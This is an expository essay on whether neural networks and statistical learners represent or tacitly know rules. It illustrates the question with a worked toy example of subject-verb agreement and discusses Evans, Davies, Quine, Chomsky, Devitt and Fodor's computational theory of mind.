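# Do Neural Networks and Statistical Learners Represent Knowledge? Eliminativism, Deflationism and the Computational Theory of Mind

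## The question and the terms it needs

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something else, as a belief about the weather stands for the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry traces the theory that minds work by means of such states back at least to Aristotle. Neural networks are a new kind of case for this theory. A network starts with random numbers, and training adjusts them until its answers fit a set of examples. The trained network often behaves as if it knew the rules of English grammar or the facts of geography, though nobody wrote either into it. Some philosophers hold that the network's internal states represent those rules and facts. Others want to stop describing networks in terms of representation, and a third group keeps the description because it is useful, but holds that the machinery would run the same without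 it.

The dispute is easier to follow with an example small enough to work through by hand, such as English subject-verb agreement (*the key is*, *the keys are*).

### Eight sentences, two learners

In this report, a learner is any system whose internal settings come from fitting data, whether it is a table of counts or a neural network. For example, a learner could be trained on eight sentences that pair each of the subjects *the key*, *the keys*, *the cabinet* and *the cabinets* once with *old* and once with *here*, always with the right verb, as in *the key is old* and *the keys are here*.

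The first learner counts pairs of neighbouring words and stores only those counts. It makes predictions using the method in *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), dividing the number of times a pair occurs by the number of times its first word occurs.

| Previous word | Followed by *is* | Followed by *are* |
|---|---|---|
| key | 2 | 0 |
| keys | 0 | 2 |
| cabinet | 2 | 0 |
| cabinets | 0 | 2 |

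After *keys*, then, the probability of *are* is 2/2 = 1. The table gets every verb right.

The second learner is a neural network, a set of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. Only training changes the weights, while the activations are recomputed for each input. This network has four input units (one per noun), one "hidden" unit and two output units (for *is* and *are*). For each noun, the matching input unit is set to 1 and the others to 0. The hidden unit's function, tanh, maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1, and the softmax function turns the two output sums into probabilities that add up to 1. *Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) goes through the same arithmetic for larger networks.

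Suppose the weight from *keys* to the hidden unit starts at 0.2, and the weights from the hidden unit to *are* and *is* start at 0.5 and −0.5. Given *keys*, the hidden unit's activation is tanh(0.2), about 0.20. The output sums are then 0.10 for *are* and −0.10 for *is*, which gives *are* a probability of 0.55, barely above chance.

Training now measures the error. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the right word received: here −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, where a perfect prediction would score zero. Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure known as gradient descent. For weights into an output unit the change has a simple form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry gives as the delta rule:

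$$\text{change} = \text{learning rate} \times (\text{desired} - \text{actual}) \times \text{activation of the sending unit}$$

With a learning rate of 1 (far larger than usual, to keep the example short), the weight to *are* rises by (1 − 0.55) × 0.20, or 0.09. The weight from *keys* to the hidden unit is harder to adjust, because nobody has specified a desired value for a hidden unit. Backpropagation calculates how much the hidden unit contributed to the error at the outputs and uses the result to adjust the weight, which rises from 0.20 to 0.63. After this one correction, *are* has a probability of 0.66.

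Repeating the procedure over the eight sentences pushes the weights of the plural nouns up and those of the singular nouns down. Suppose training stops with the noun weights at 1.2 and −1.2 and the output weights at 2.2 and −2.2. The hidden unit's activation is 0.83 after either plural noun and −0.83 after either singular one, and the network gives the right verb a probability of 0.98 every time.

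Both learners favour the right verb, but does either represent the rule that a verb agrees with its subject? The question would be easy to answer for a conventional computer program, because the programmer would have written the rule as a line of code. Neither learner contains such a line. Conventional programs are the model for the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is computation that operates on internal representations according to their form.

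For the full rule of English, the answer has to be no. Both learners look only at the preceding word, so after *the keys to the cabinet* both favour *is*. More data does not help. Adding *the keys to the cabinet are old* to the training sentences twice raises the count for *cabinet are* to 2, and the table then favours neither verb after *cabinet*, whatever the subject was. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit in a transformer, the design behind current language models, with all its layers removed. Such a model predicts from the present word alone, so at best it approximates the word-pair statistics. Tables of longer sequences work for some sentences but not all, because any number of words can come between subject and verb.

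The insides of the two learners do differ, though. The table keeps *keys* and *cabinets* in separate rows with nothing in common. In the network both run through one hidden unit, which takes the same value for both, and this matters as soon as a new verb turns up. Train both learners on one more sentence, *the keys have rust*. The table now allows *have* after *keys* and still gives it zero after *cabinets*. Add a third output to the network for *have*, with a starting weight of zero, and one correction raises the probability of *have* after *cabinets* from 0.13 to 0.33, while after *cabinet* it falls from 0.13 to 0.08. The network had met *have* after neither. The two learners have different inductive biases, an inductive bias being whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others that fit its data equally well. (A single hidden unit leaves little room for anything else. A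 bigger network could have kept the four nouns apart.)

Real networks do much more than the toy network. According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a mechanism for the full rule has to register the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position and produce the matching form. The toy network has no way to carry the number forward. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested a network with 50 hidden units that reads a sentence word by word and carries its state forward. When trained specifically to predict the verb's number, it erred in 0.83% of cases overall and in 17.6% when four nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases, and they concluded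 that next-word prediction was too weak a training signal. That conclusion looks out of date. Yao and colleagues tested ten training runs of a transformer that learned from next-word prediction alone, and its median accuracy on sentences with one intervening noun reached 96.9% within the first 2% of training.

Such models also contain a version of the count table, so a language model is in this respect partly both kinds of learner. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes a search through trained transformers for the weights that do word-pair prediction. It reports that these weights make up less than 0.2% of the total and are both necessary and sufficient for basic next-word predictions.

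### Vehicle, content and error

Engineers such as Jurafsky and Martin simply call a hidden layer a representation of the input. In their example, a network computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its hidden layer gives the same value to both input pairs for which the answer is "true", much as the toy network gives one value to both plural nouns. Most philosophers require more than this to call something a representation.

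A representation here is an internal state that stands for something and can do so wrongly. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, which in the example is the hidden unit's activation of 0.83. The content is what the vehicle stands for, perhaps *this noun is plural*. The two can vary independently. If we reverse the sign of every weight into and out of the hidden unit, the network behaves exactly as before, but an activation of −0.83 now has the effect that 0.83 had.

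Representations differ from signs in that they can be wrong. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a discussion among neuroscientists and philosophers, the philosopher Edouard Machery contrasts smoke with a map. Smoke indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a city. Machery and the cognitive scientist Luis Favela had surveyed about 800 researchers on how they use the word "representation", and found neuroscientists extremely unwilling to say that brain activity misrepresents anything. They take this to mean that neuroscientists use the word both for signs like smoke and for representations like maps.

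It is unclear which of the two the hidden unit resembles. Suppose a larger network processes nouns letter by letter, and the word *lens* drives its hidden unit to 0.83. If the unit's content is *this noun is plural*, it misrepresents a singular noun. If the content is *this noun ends in s*, the unit is correct, and the mistake occurs in the later step from ending to verb. The numbers are the same under both interpretations, so if anything determines the content, it must be something besides the numbers.

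Another ambiguity is between indicative content, which describes how things are, and imperative content, which directs what is to happen. Most work on representation concerns indicative content, but most theorists recognise both, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Mental Representation*. An activation of 0.83 could mean *that noun was plural* or *produce "are"*, and nothing in so small a network separates the two. They may be separable in a real language model. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used an auxiliary network to pick out recurring patterns, or features, in the activations of the small model Pythia-70m. They found different features for a plural noun, a plural subject and an upcoming plural verb.

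Someone who opens the cabinet because she wants the keys and believes they are inside has two propositional attitudes, states directed at something a sentence can express. Explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states, as people routinely do, is called folk psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the representational theory of mind holds that being in such a state means standing in the appropriate relation to a mental representation with the right content. But having a representation does not imply having a belief. States in the early visual cortex may well represent edges, but nobody would call them a person's beliefs about edges. A network could likewise have representations without beliefs.

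### Four positions on the same network

Defenders of all the main positions can accept every number in the example. They differ over what else there is to say.

Realism about representation is the view that internal states have contents regardless of anyone's interest in describing them. On a strong version, which Frances Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes as the received view, a state has its content essentially, so with a different content it would be a different type of state. Realists have to explain where content comes from. Nicholas Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* describes the task as saying, in naturalistic terms, what makes something a representation and what gives it its content. For a realist, there is a fact about whether 0.83 means *plural*, *ends in s*, or nothing. A realist could still hold that states of the human brain have contents and that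 a single unit trained on eight sentences does not.

Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. Its best-known defender, Paul Churchland, argues that folk psychology is a failing theory. On this view, neither the network nor any English speaker believes that *keys* is plural, but the hidden unit may still represent plurality in a way that no sentence captures.

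Eliminativism about all representations goes further and denies that any internal state stands for anything. On this view, the hidden unit's activation rises after some inputs, falls after others, and raises or lowers the probability of *are*, and nothing more needs explaining. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work on neural networks helped inspire people who think cognition is best explained without inner representations. After the survey, Favela preferred to drop the term altogether, though scientists can drop a confused term without denying that minds represent.

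Deflationism sits between realism and wholesale elimination. It holds that internal states are real, but that theorists ascribe content to them for explanatory purposes, and that this content rests on no special relation to the world. Egan defends a view of this kind. A deflationist would accept that the hidden unit and its effects are real, but would treat *plural* as a label that suits someone studying grammar. For someone studying spelling, *ends in s* might be a better label. Solinsky and Pakhomov take a similar approach when they let a feature take its meaning from the causal chains it belongs to, and speak only "loosely" of meaning in the human sense. This doesn't necessarily make them deflationists, since theirs is a working method and many realists also think that causal role determines content.

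### Information, representation, knowledge

People who disagree about whether a network "knows grammar" are often answering different questions. One is whether the network carries information about grammar. A state carries information about a feature if knowing the state makes the feature easier to predict. This condition is easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, and the count table carries information about grammar. Jurafsky and Martin remark that word-pair probabilities encode some facts "strictly syntactic in nature", such as that a verb usually follows *to*. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations.

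Whether the state represents the feature is a harder question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, require two things besides information. The system has to use the information in producing its behaviour, and there has to be a standard by which the state can be wrong. Most theories derive this standard from the state's function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do. A system can carry information without using it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features with which Pythia-70m marks plural nouns affect the verb. A probe would find number in all of them, but only those that affect the verb pass the test of causal intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing whether behaviour changes as an interpretation of that state predicts. When the researchers removed these features from a plural subject, the model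 produced a singular verb.

Knowledge ordinarily also requires truth and some form of justification or reliability, and most philosophers would add belief. Because few networks can justify anything, the claim is usually about tacit knowledge, which is ascribed to a system that cannot state it. Linguists, for example, ascribe knowledge of grammar to speakers who have never learned grammatical terms. The case for such knowledge then rests mostly on reliability, which can mislead. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, without anything that marks the sentence's structure. It still chose the wrong verb form only 4.2% of the time on ordinary Wikipedia text, but mostly because typical sentences are easy. Its error rate rose to 46.4% when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject.

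A network's accuracy can also vary with the particular words in a sentence. This happened in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), even though the recurrent network clearly beat a table of word sequences on simple agreement. A speaker who had the general rule should apply it equally well to *author* and *pilot*, so a network whose accuracy depends on the choice of word may have learned many separate facts about words that an observer mistakes for one rule.

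The hidden unit in the eight-sentence network carries information about number, and the choice of verb depends on it. Whether the unit represents number depends on what would count as its being wrong, which is the difficulty that came up with *lens*. It plainly does not know the agreement rule, because the rule its weights implement, which is to match the verb to the word just before it, is false of English.

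## Behaving as a rule says, and having the rule inside

The eight-sentence network and the count table both match each verb to the word just before it, so in one sense they follow the same rule. But "following a rule" can mean several things. A system's behaviour may merely fit the rule, meaning that the rule describes it correctly. The system may embody the rule, meaning that a mechanism inside it produces the behaviour and the parts of that mechanism carry out the parts of the rule. Or the rule may guide the system, meaning that the system stores a statement of the rule, looks it up and acts on it.

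### Planets and a chess queen

Planets fit Kepler's laws. The third of these connects the time $T$ that a planet takes to go round the Sun with its mean distance $a$ from the Sun. With time in years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance,

$$T^2 = a^3$$

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so by Kepler's third law its year should last √(1.524³), or 1.88, Earth years, and it does. Mars fits the law without consulting it. It also doesn't embody the law in any obvious way, since nothing in Mars or around it squares a time or cubes a distance. The Sun's gravity pulls on the planet from moment to moment, and the law about whole orbits follows from that. However, a single cause, the Sun's mass, explains why all eight planets fit the law. If the Sun were twice as massive and the orbits kept their sizes, every planet's year would shrink by the same factor, √2.

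A chess program is harder to classify. In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's criticism of a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But none of the program's explicit representations amounted to "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a program could come to have such a habit.

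The program might consider its pieces in order of value and turn to the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. That ought to keep the queen at home. But suppose the routine that scores moves suits the middle and end of the game, and so favours aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few score well, and the program reaches the queen much too soon. Alternatively, the program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal. Or the program might simply contain an instruction to deploy the queen early. (Dennett's story rules out an explicit goal in the program's memory, but perhaps not this.)

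Each program's behaviour fits the queen rule, but only the program with the instruction embodies it. The causes of the behaviour differ, and so do the ways to stop it. Rescoring the moves would stop it in the over-aggressive program. The program with weak tactics would keep its queen at home if its opponents played worse, even with no change to the program.

Even there, Cummins denies that the program believes it should deploy its queen. The program represents the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and reasons from that record. But it executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch", and it cannot use the instruction as a premise or check it against evidence. The text of the instruction may well be on a disk, but only the interpreter, a separate piece of software that runs the program, reads it there.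 If an engineer built the same program directly into circuits, it would play the same way without that text.

A system stores a rule explicitly when it can retrieve and use a statement of the rule, and implicitly when the rule exists only in the way the system processes its inputs. This distinction complicates the comparison with conventional software. A line of code that states the agreement rule is explicit for the interpreter, but the program that the interpreter runs may only embody the rule. Some authors use "implicit" more loosely for whatever is hard to find. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, distinguishes rules that take interpretive work to find from structures that no one could describe as a rule even in principle. An agreement mechanism buried in a network's weights would be hard to find but could still be described as a rule.

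### Quine's two grammars

W. V. Quine was suspicious of anything between a rule fitting behavior and a rule guiding it. For Quine, a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, describes two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and close to Latin, the other streamlined, that generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, without guiding them.

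Quine's target was Noam Chomsky, whose linguistics assumes that native speakers unconsciously have one particular grammar in mind. Quine asked what could make one of two equivalent grammars the speaker's own. For example, one grammar might build *the old keys* from *the old* and *keys*, and another from *the* and *old keys*, while both accept the same strings of words. He thought linguists could not settle the matter by asking speakers which grouping is real, because linguists do not yet understand that question themselves and are still looking for a test that would give it meaning.

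He did not rule out an answer to the question, but the evidence for one must come from something speakers are disposed to do beyond accepting and rejecting sentences, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and refusing others. The challenge applies well beyond grammar, since two trained networks can compute the same function by different algorithms.

Chomsky replied that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. Several theories always fit the observations, and scientists choose between them by collecting other kinds of evidence, which for linguists might include how children learn or how other languages work. On this view, a grammar is a hypothesis about a real state of the speaker, which Chomsky called tacit knowledge. When philosophers objected to the word "knowledge", he offered "cognizing" instead. Cognizing a rule is much like knowing it, except that the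 speaker may be unable to become conscious of it. The reply is fair up to a point, since physicists do not abandon a theory because someone might devise a rival. But Quine's two grammars agree on every possible sentence, so Chomsky still has to say what kind of fact about the speaker his other evidence supports.

Stephen Stich objected in 1971 that this state, whatever it is, looks very little like knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* entry, Stich held that people who know something have usually thought of it at some time and will say it if asked. At the very least, they can understand a statement of it. English speakers can't understand statements of most of the rules that linguists propose. One well-known rule, in a version from the 1980s, reads "An anaphor must be bound in its local domain." It explains why speakers accept *John likes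 himself* and reject *John's mother likes himself*. Understanding the rule requires knowing what binding is, which in turn requires the concept of "c-command", a relation between positions in a sentence's tree diagram. Most speakers have never heard of c-command. The entry compares them to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations that she doesn't need to know.

Barrios, in *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*, turns the objection into an explicit argument:

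1. Believing a proposition requires having the concepts that occur in it.
2. Ordinary speakers do not have concepts such as c-command.
3. So ordinary speakers do not believe the rules that contain those concepts.

If knowledge requires belief, they do not know the rules either. The second premise is the weak point. The linguist James Higginbotham accepted that speakers have the concept of c-command, though not consciously. Barrios objects that young schoolchildren judge sentences with *himself* accurately, as do children with Williams syndrome, who typically score between 50 and 70 on IQ tests. It would be odd to credit these children with a technical concept that university students struggle to learn. He also proposes that someone has a concept only if it can play a part in more than one area of their thinking. By that criterion, a child who can apply c-command only to pronouns doesn't have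 the concept.

Thomas Nagel had suggested a way round the difficulty. A speaker who has conformed to a grammatical rule for years may recognise it from the inside when someone states it clearly, much as a patient in psychoanalysis comes to acknowledge an unconscious motive. This seems right for "a plural subject takes a plural verb". Stich doubted that it could happen with the technical rules that make up most of a modern grammar.

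Stich's objection is a strong argument against the claim that speakers believe the rules, but it leaves open whether something in a speaker is organised as the rules describe. Gareth Evans tried to say what evidence would settle that question.

### A language of one hundred sentences

Evans's 1981 paper describes a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy".

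One theory of this language is a list with an axiom for each sentence. Its axiom for *Gb* states that *Gb* is true if and only if Harry is happy, and there are 99 more like it. Another theory has an axiom for each word and one for combining them, 21 in all. To find out what *Gb* means, it takes three steps:

- The name *b* stands for Harry.
- The predicate *G* applies to a thing if and only if that thing is happy.
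- A sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name stands for.

These imply that *Gb* is true if and only if Harry is happy. The two theories raise Quine's challenge on a small scale. They agree on all 100 sentences, so we cannot tell from a speaker's understanding of the sentences which theory is the speaker's own.

Evans proposed that to say someone tacitly knows a theory is to ascribe to them a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. These dispositions have to be real states of the speaker. A speaker who tacitly knows the theory with word axioms relies on one state to understand all ten sentences containing *a*, while a speaker who tacitly knows only the list has a separate state for each. The difference shows when the speaker learns or forgets something.

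Suppose a speaker has mastered every word except the name *j* and now learns what *Fj* means. A speaker with word axioms has thereby learned who *j* is, and understands the other nine sentences about *j* without being taught them. A speaker with the list would have to learn each of those nine separately. The two speakers can also lose different sentences. If the state for *a* fails in a speaker with word axioms, all ten sentences containing *a* are lost and the other ninety survive. If the state for *F* fails as well, the total loss is 19 sentences, because *Fa* contains both words. A speaker with the list could lose *Fa* alone.

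Such evidence would be strong. If each sentence had an independent state and damage struck at random, losing exactly the ten sentences with *a* would be extremely unlikely. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, and only 20 of them give ten sentences that all share a name or all share a predicate.

A third theory drops the combining axiom and has the axiom for each predicate cover combination as well. Its axiom for *F* states that a sentence joining *F* to any name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) credits Martin Davies with the idea of distinguishing this theory from the one with 21 axioms by looking at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose speakers find that they have misunderstood how words combine, and that every sentence is really about yesterday. A speaker with a separate combining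 axiom can fix this with one correction, while a speaker without one has to make ten, one for each predicate.

| Sentences affected by | List of sentences | Word axioms and a combining axiom | Combining built into the predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning one sentence with a new name | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Losing the axiom for one sentence or word | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Correcting one axiom on how words combine | 1 | 100 | 10 |

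The count table and the eight-sentence network differ in much the same way. Erase the table's row for *keys*, and the other three nouns are unaffected. Hold the network's hidden unit at zero, and every noun leaves *is* and *are* with even odds. Cut only the connection from *keys*, and only *keys* suffers. The learning evidence points the same way, because a single sentence with *have* after *keys* changed the network's predictions after *cabinets* and did nothing to the table's. By Evans's test the network tacitly knows a general rule about plural nouns, and the table knows four separate facts. (The rule is still false of English, so "knows" is generous.)

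### Davies, a starved memory and a crane

Davies saw that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who does have the list, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, one for each sentence. The cells need two types of nutrient, and the supply lines happen to run along the rows and columns. If one line fails, ten cells starve together, and the speaker loses exactly the sentences with *a*. This looks like the loss of a word, but the supply lines have nothing to do with what the words mean. The calculation with 17 trillion possibilities is wrong here because it relies on the cells being damaged independently.

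Davies's diagnosis was that the supply system is not sensitive to the information in the cells. Revision therefore looked like better evidence, because correcting a belief about *a* should depend on what the speaker took *a* to mean. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether this evidence is enough. Someone could presumably invent a supply system that imitates the pattern of revision too, and Davies had no full account of what makes a causal process informational.

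Davies gave a definition in terms of causal structure in a 1990 paper, and Budding sets it out as three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, wherever several of its input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, some component must work, in Davies's words, "as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". Third, the inputs in those pairs must share some physical property that activates this component. A network that answers "Paris" to ten differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower meets the second, central condition if one internal process produces all ten answers. A network that memorised ten separate question-answer pairs would give the same answers without meeting it. One can tell the two networks apart by changing an internal process and seeing how many answers change.

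Without the demand for meaningful inputs and outputs, the test would be far too easy to pass. A crane in flight stays up and steers in ways that fit the laws of aerodynamics. A theory of its flight might have one axiom for the lift of the wings and another for the steadying effect of the tail. Injuries would follow the same division, so damage to the tail would impair every manoeuvre that depends on it and spare the others. If matching patterns of loss were sufficient, the crane would tacitly know aerodynamics. The planets would also know some astronomy, since the mass of the Sun is a common factor in their motions.

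Davies can deny that the planets or the crane's feathers have tacit knowledge, because neither the position of Mars nor the state of a feather stands for anything. But the crane's nervous system may well have states that register airspeed and others that control the muscles, and one mechanism might link the two in many different manoeuvres. Perhaps we should accept that such a bird tacitly knows something about its own flight, though not the equations in a textbook. Whether it does depends on which states have meanings, and Budding notes that Davies left that question largely open. Davies's account of tacit knowledge therefore presupposes an account of representation.

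Davies did not think that connectionist (neural) networks would qualify. In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. In a network that spreads each word over many units, the activations for *coffee* in "drinking coffee" differ somewhat from those in "a cup of coffee". No property is exactly the same in every case, so nothing guarantees that a single mechanism handles them all. The statement "this network has a rule about coffee" can therefore be at best approximately true. The toy network is an exception only because it is so small that its one hidden unit takes exactly the same value, 0.83, after both plural nouns.

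Budding replies that exact sameness is not required. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If similar inputs reliably lead to the same processing, that processing is the common cause Davies was looking for. As preliminary evidence, Budding cites experiments by Meng and colleagues, who altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to questions with different wording, as we would expect if the answers had a common cause rather than being memorised separately.

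This reply accepts Davies's description of networks but disputes how much it matters, and sometimes it will matter a good deal. If a network's states for a word vary with context, damage may remove the word from some sentences but not others, so the losses would no longer come in groups of ten. The recurrent network whose accuracy on agreement varied with the choice of noun may have been like this. Whether such a network tacitly knows the rule roughly, or knows several narrower rules, depends partly on how much irregularity one will tolerate.

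Evans would not have called any of this belief. He compared it to the state of a rat that has once been sick and now avoids a certain food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use the belief for many purposes, such as warning the family, harming an enemy, or building up immunity with small daily doses, whereas the rat can only avoid the food. Tacit knowledge of what *a* stands for resembles the rat's state, since it serves only speaking and understanding. This answers Stich's objection, because a state so cut off from the rest of the speaker's thought does not require the speaker to have the linguist's concepts. But "knowledge" may then be the wrong word. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that it is, since the state has no connection with reasons or justification.

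### The regress of rules

According to an old argument, statements alone are never enough for following a rule, although a stored statement of the rule has so far looked like the strongest form of rule-following.

In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, Achilles shows the Tortoise two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts the premises but asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles answers that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise has him write this down as a third premise and asks the same question again. Every rule of inference that Achilles supplies becomes another premise, so they never reach the conclusion.

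Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule. Suppose a speaker chooses *are* after *the keys to the cabinet* by consulting the rule "a plural subject takes a plural verb". The speaker has to pick this rule from many others and recognize that *keys*, not *cabinet*, is the subject, which can also be done well or badly. If doing this well always requires consulting another rule, the speaker needs a rule for applying the first rule, then a rule for applying that one, and so on without end, and never chooses a verb.

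Defenders of stored rules, Fodor among them, reply that some operations are built in. A computer's processor can add two numbers without looking up how, because its circuits produce the sum when the numbers and the signal to add arrive. A complicated task breaks down into simpler and simpler ones until only built-in operations remain. The regress therefore ends after a finite number of steps, and stored rules are possible, as any working computer shows.

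But the reply concedes that, at the bottom level, the machine's behaviour fits a rule that the machine does not represent. So the fact that a system's behaviour reliably fits a rule does not show that the system stores the rule. Whether an ability is built in or depends on stored rules is an empirical question for each ability. Addition is built into a processor, but most people had to memorise a procedure for it. Verb agreement might depend on stored rules, or a brain or a network might come to do it as directly as the processor adds. Cummins goes further, arguing that whatever a system knows can affect its behaviour only because of the instructions it executes, so executing a rule is more basic than knowing one.

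### Competence as a skill

Michael Devitt thinks that speaking a language is largely like this. He writes in *Ignorance of Language* (2006) that a competent speaker of a language "could be totally ignorant of it" (quoted in Smith 2006, *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*). Devitt takes competence to be a skill. The rules of grammar describe the sentences that the skill produces, and a correct description of those sentences doesn't reveal how speakers produce them. A linguist can therefore have excellent evidence for a grammar without any evidence that speakers represent it.

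An example from Cummins about expert repairers makes the idea plausible. A novice whose appliance won't start remembers that unplugged appliances don't start and works out that the plug needs checking, while an expert just checks the plug. The expert is faster and makes different mistakes because the expert no longer goes through that step of reasoning. Children learning their first language may never go through the novice's stage, since nobody gives them the rules to begin with.

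Smith agrees that speakers have no propositional knowledge of grammatical rules, but objects to separating the product from the skill. The sentences that linguists study have structure that is not in the sound. *Every poet respects some sculptor* can mean that each poet respects some sculptor or other, or that they all respect the same sculptor. The sound waves are the same in both cases, so if the sentence has two structures, they must be due to something in the people who speak and hear it. Smith argues that an account of what speakers do will still have to credit them with knowledge that they use.

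The example shows that a description of the sounds is not enough, but not that speakers represent the rules. A skilled mechanism could also settle on one structure or the other without any statement of how to do so. A defender of Devitt could therefore grant that the mind supplies the structure and still deny that it knows the grammar.

In *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, Slezak objects that Devitt misreads Chomsky. Devitt takes Chomsky to mean that speakers represent the rules as a picture represents its subject, a reading Chomsky explicitly rejected. Slezak instead compares Chomsky's grammars to Descartes's 1637 account of depth perception, in which people use the positions of their two eyes to judge how far away an object is, as a surveyor measures a distance from two stations. They need no lessons in geometry to do this, because the geometry describes what the visual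 system computes.

If that is what Chomsky meant, he and Devitt disagree less than their slogans suggest. Devitt can accept that a mechanism computes the structure of sentences without accepting that its parts correspond to the rules of a grammar. The grammar's success in describing English sentences does not establish that correspondence. Linguists need evidence like Evans's, about which sentences speakers gain or lose together, to establish it.

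## The computational theory of mind and networks without written rules

Fodor's answer to the regress, that some operations are built in, belongs to a much larger theory. He set it out in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and it is still the best-known version of the computational theory of mind. It makes three claims:

1. Propositional attitudes are relations to internal representations. To believe that the keys are old is to have a representation with that content in the role of a belief. To want them to be old is to have the same representation in a different role.
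2. These representations have parts and a syntax. As in a sentence, the contents of the parts and their arrangement fix the content of the whole.
3. Mental processes respond only to the syntax of representations, but in a way that respects their content.

Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by holding that beliefs are more like maps than sentences. The third claim is the most surprising. A physical mechanism can detect shapes and voltages but not whether something is true, so it is not obvious how it could reason.

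### Reasoning by shape

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), describe a machine that writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. If the tape reads *the keys are old & the cabinet is locked*, the machine finds the "&", copies everything to its left, and gets *the keys are old*.

The machine needs no information about keys to do this, but the step is still safe. A statement with "&" is true only when both halves are true, so whenever the whole is true, the left half is too. If we replace "&" with "or", the same copying can lead from truth to falsehood. When the keys are new and the cabinet is locked, *the keys are old or the cabinet is locked* is true, but its left half is false. The rule works because of what "&" means, although the machine only has to recognise the symbol's shape.

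On Fodor's theory, thinking consists largely of such steps. People's reasoning usually takes them from true beliefs to other true beliefs, and Fodor remarked that there would otherwise be little point in thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cash machine that pays the people before and after you but not you, from which you conclude that something is wrong with your card or your account. (This conclusion doesn't follow by form alone, since the machine may have jammed for a minute. Fodor himself came to doubt that the theory could explain reasoning of this kind.)

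The computational theory of mind requires representations because its generalisations are about them. For example, it holds that whoever accepts a representation of the form P&Q tends to accept P. Fodor and Pylyshyn define the cognitive level as the level at which states encode properties of the world. They therefore count most researchers on neural networks as allies against eliminativism about all representations. Both groups assign contents to internal states but disagree about whether those states have parts and syntax.

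### The past tense without a written rule

The first big test case in the dispute was the English past tense. Children often say *came* at first, later say *comed*, and eventually return to *came*. They also produce past tenses for verbs an experimenter has just invented, such as *ricked* for *rick*. Psychologists took this as strong evidence that children acquire a rule.

Rumelhart and McClelland opposed the view that speakers store explicit rules in a form they can't access. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), they used a network to show that the evidence didn't require such rules. Their analogy was a honeycomb, which fits a rule about hexagons because balls of wax press against one another, although the rule isn't written anywhere in the wax.

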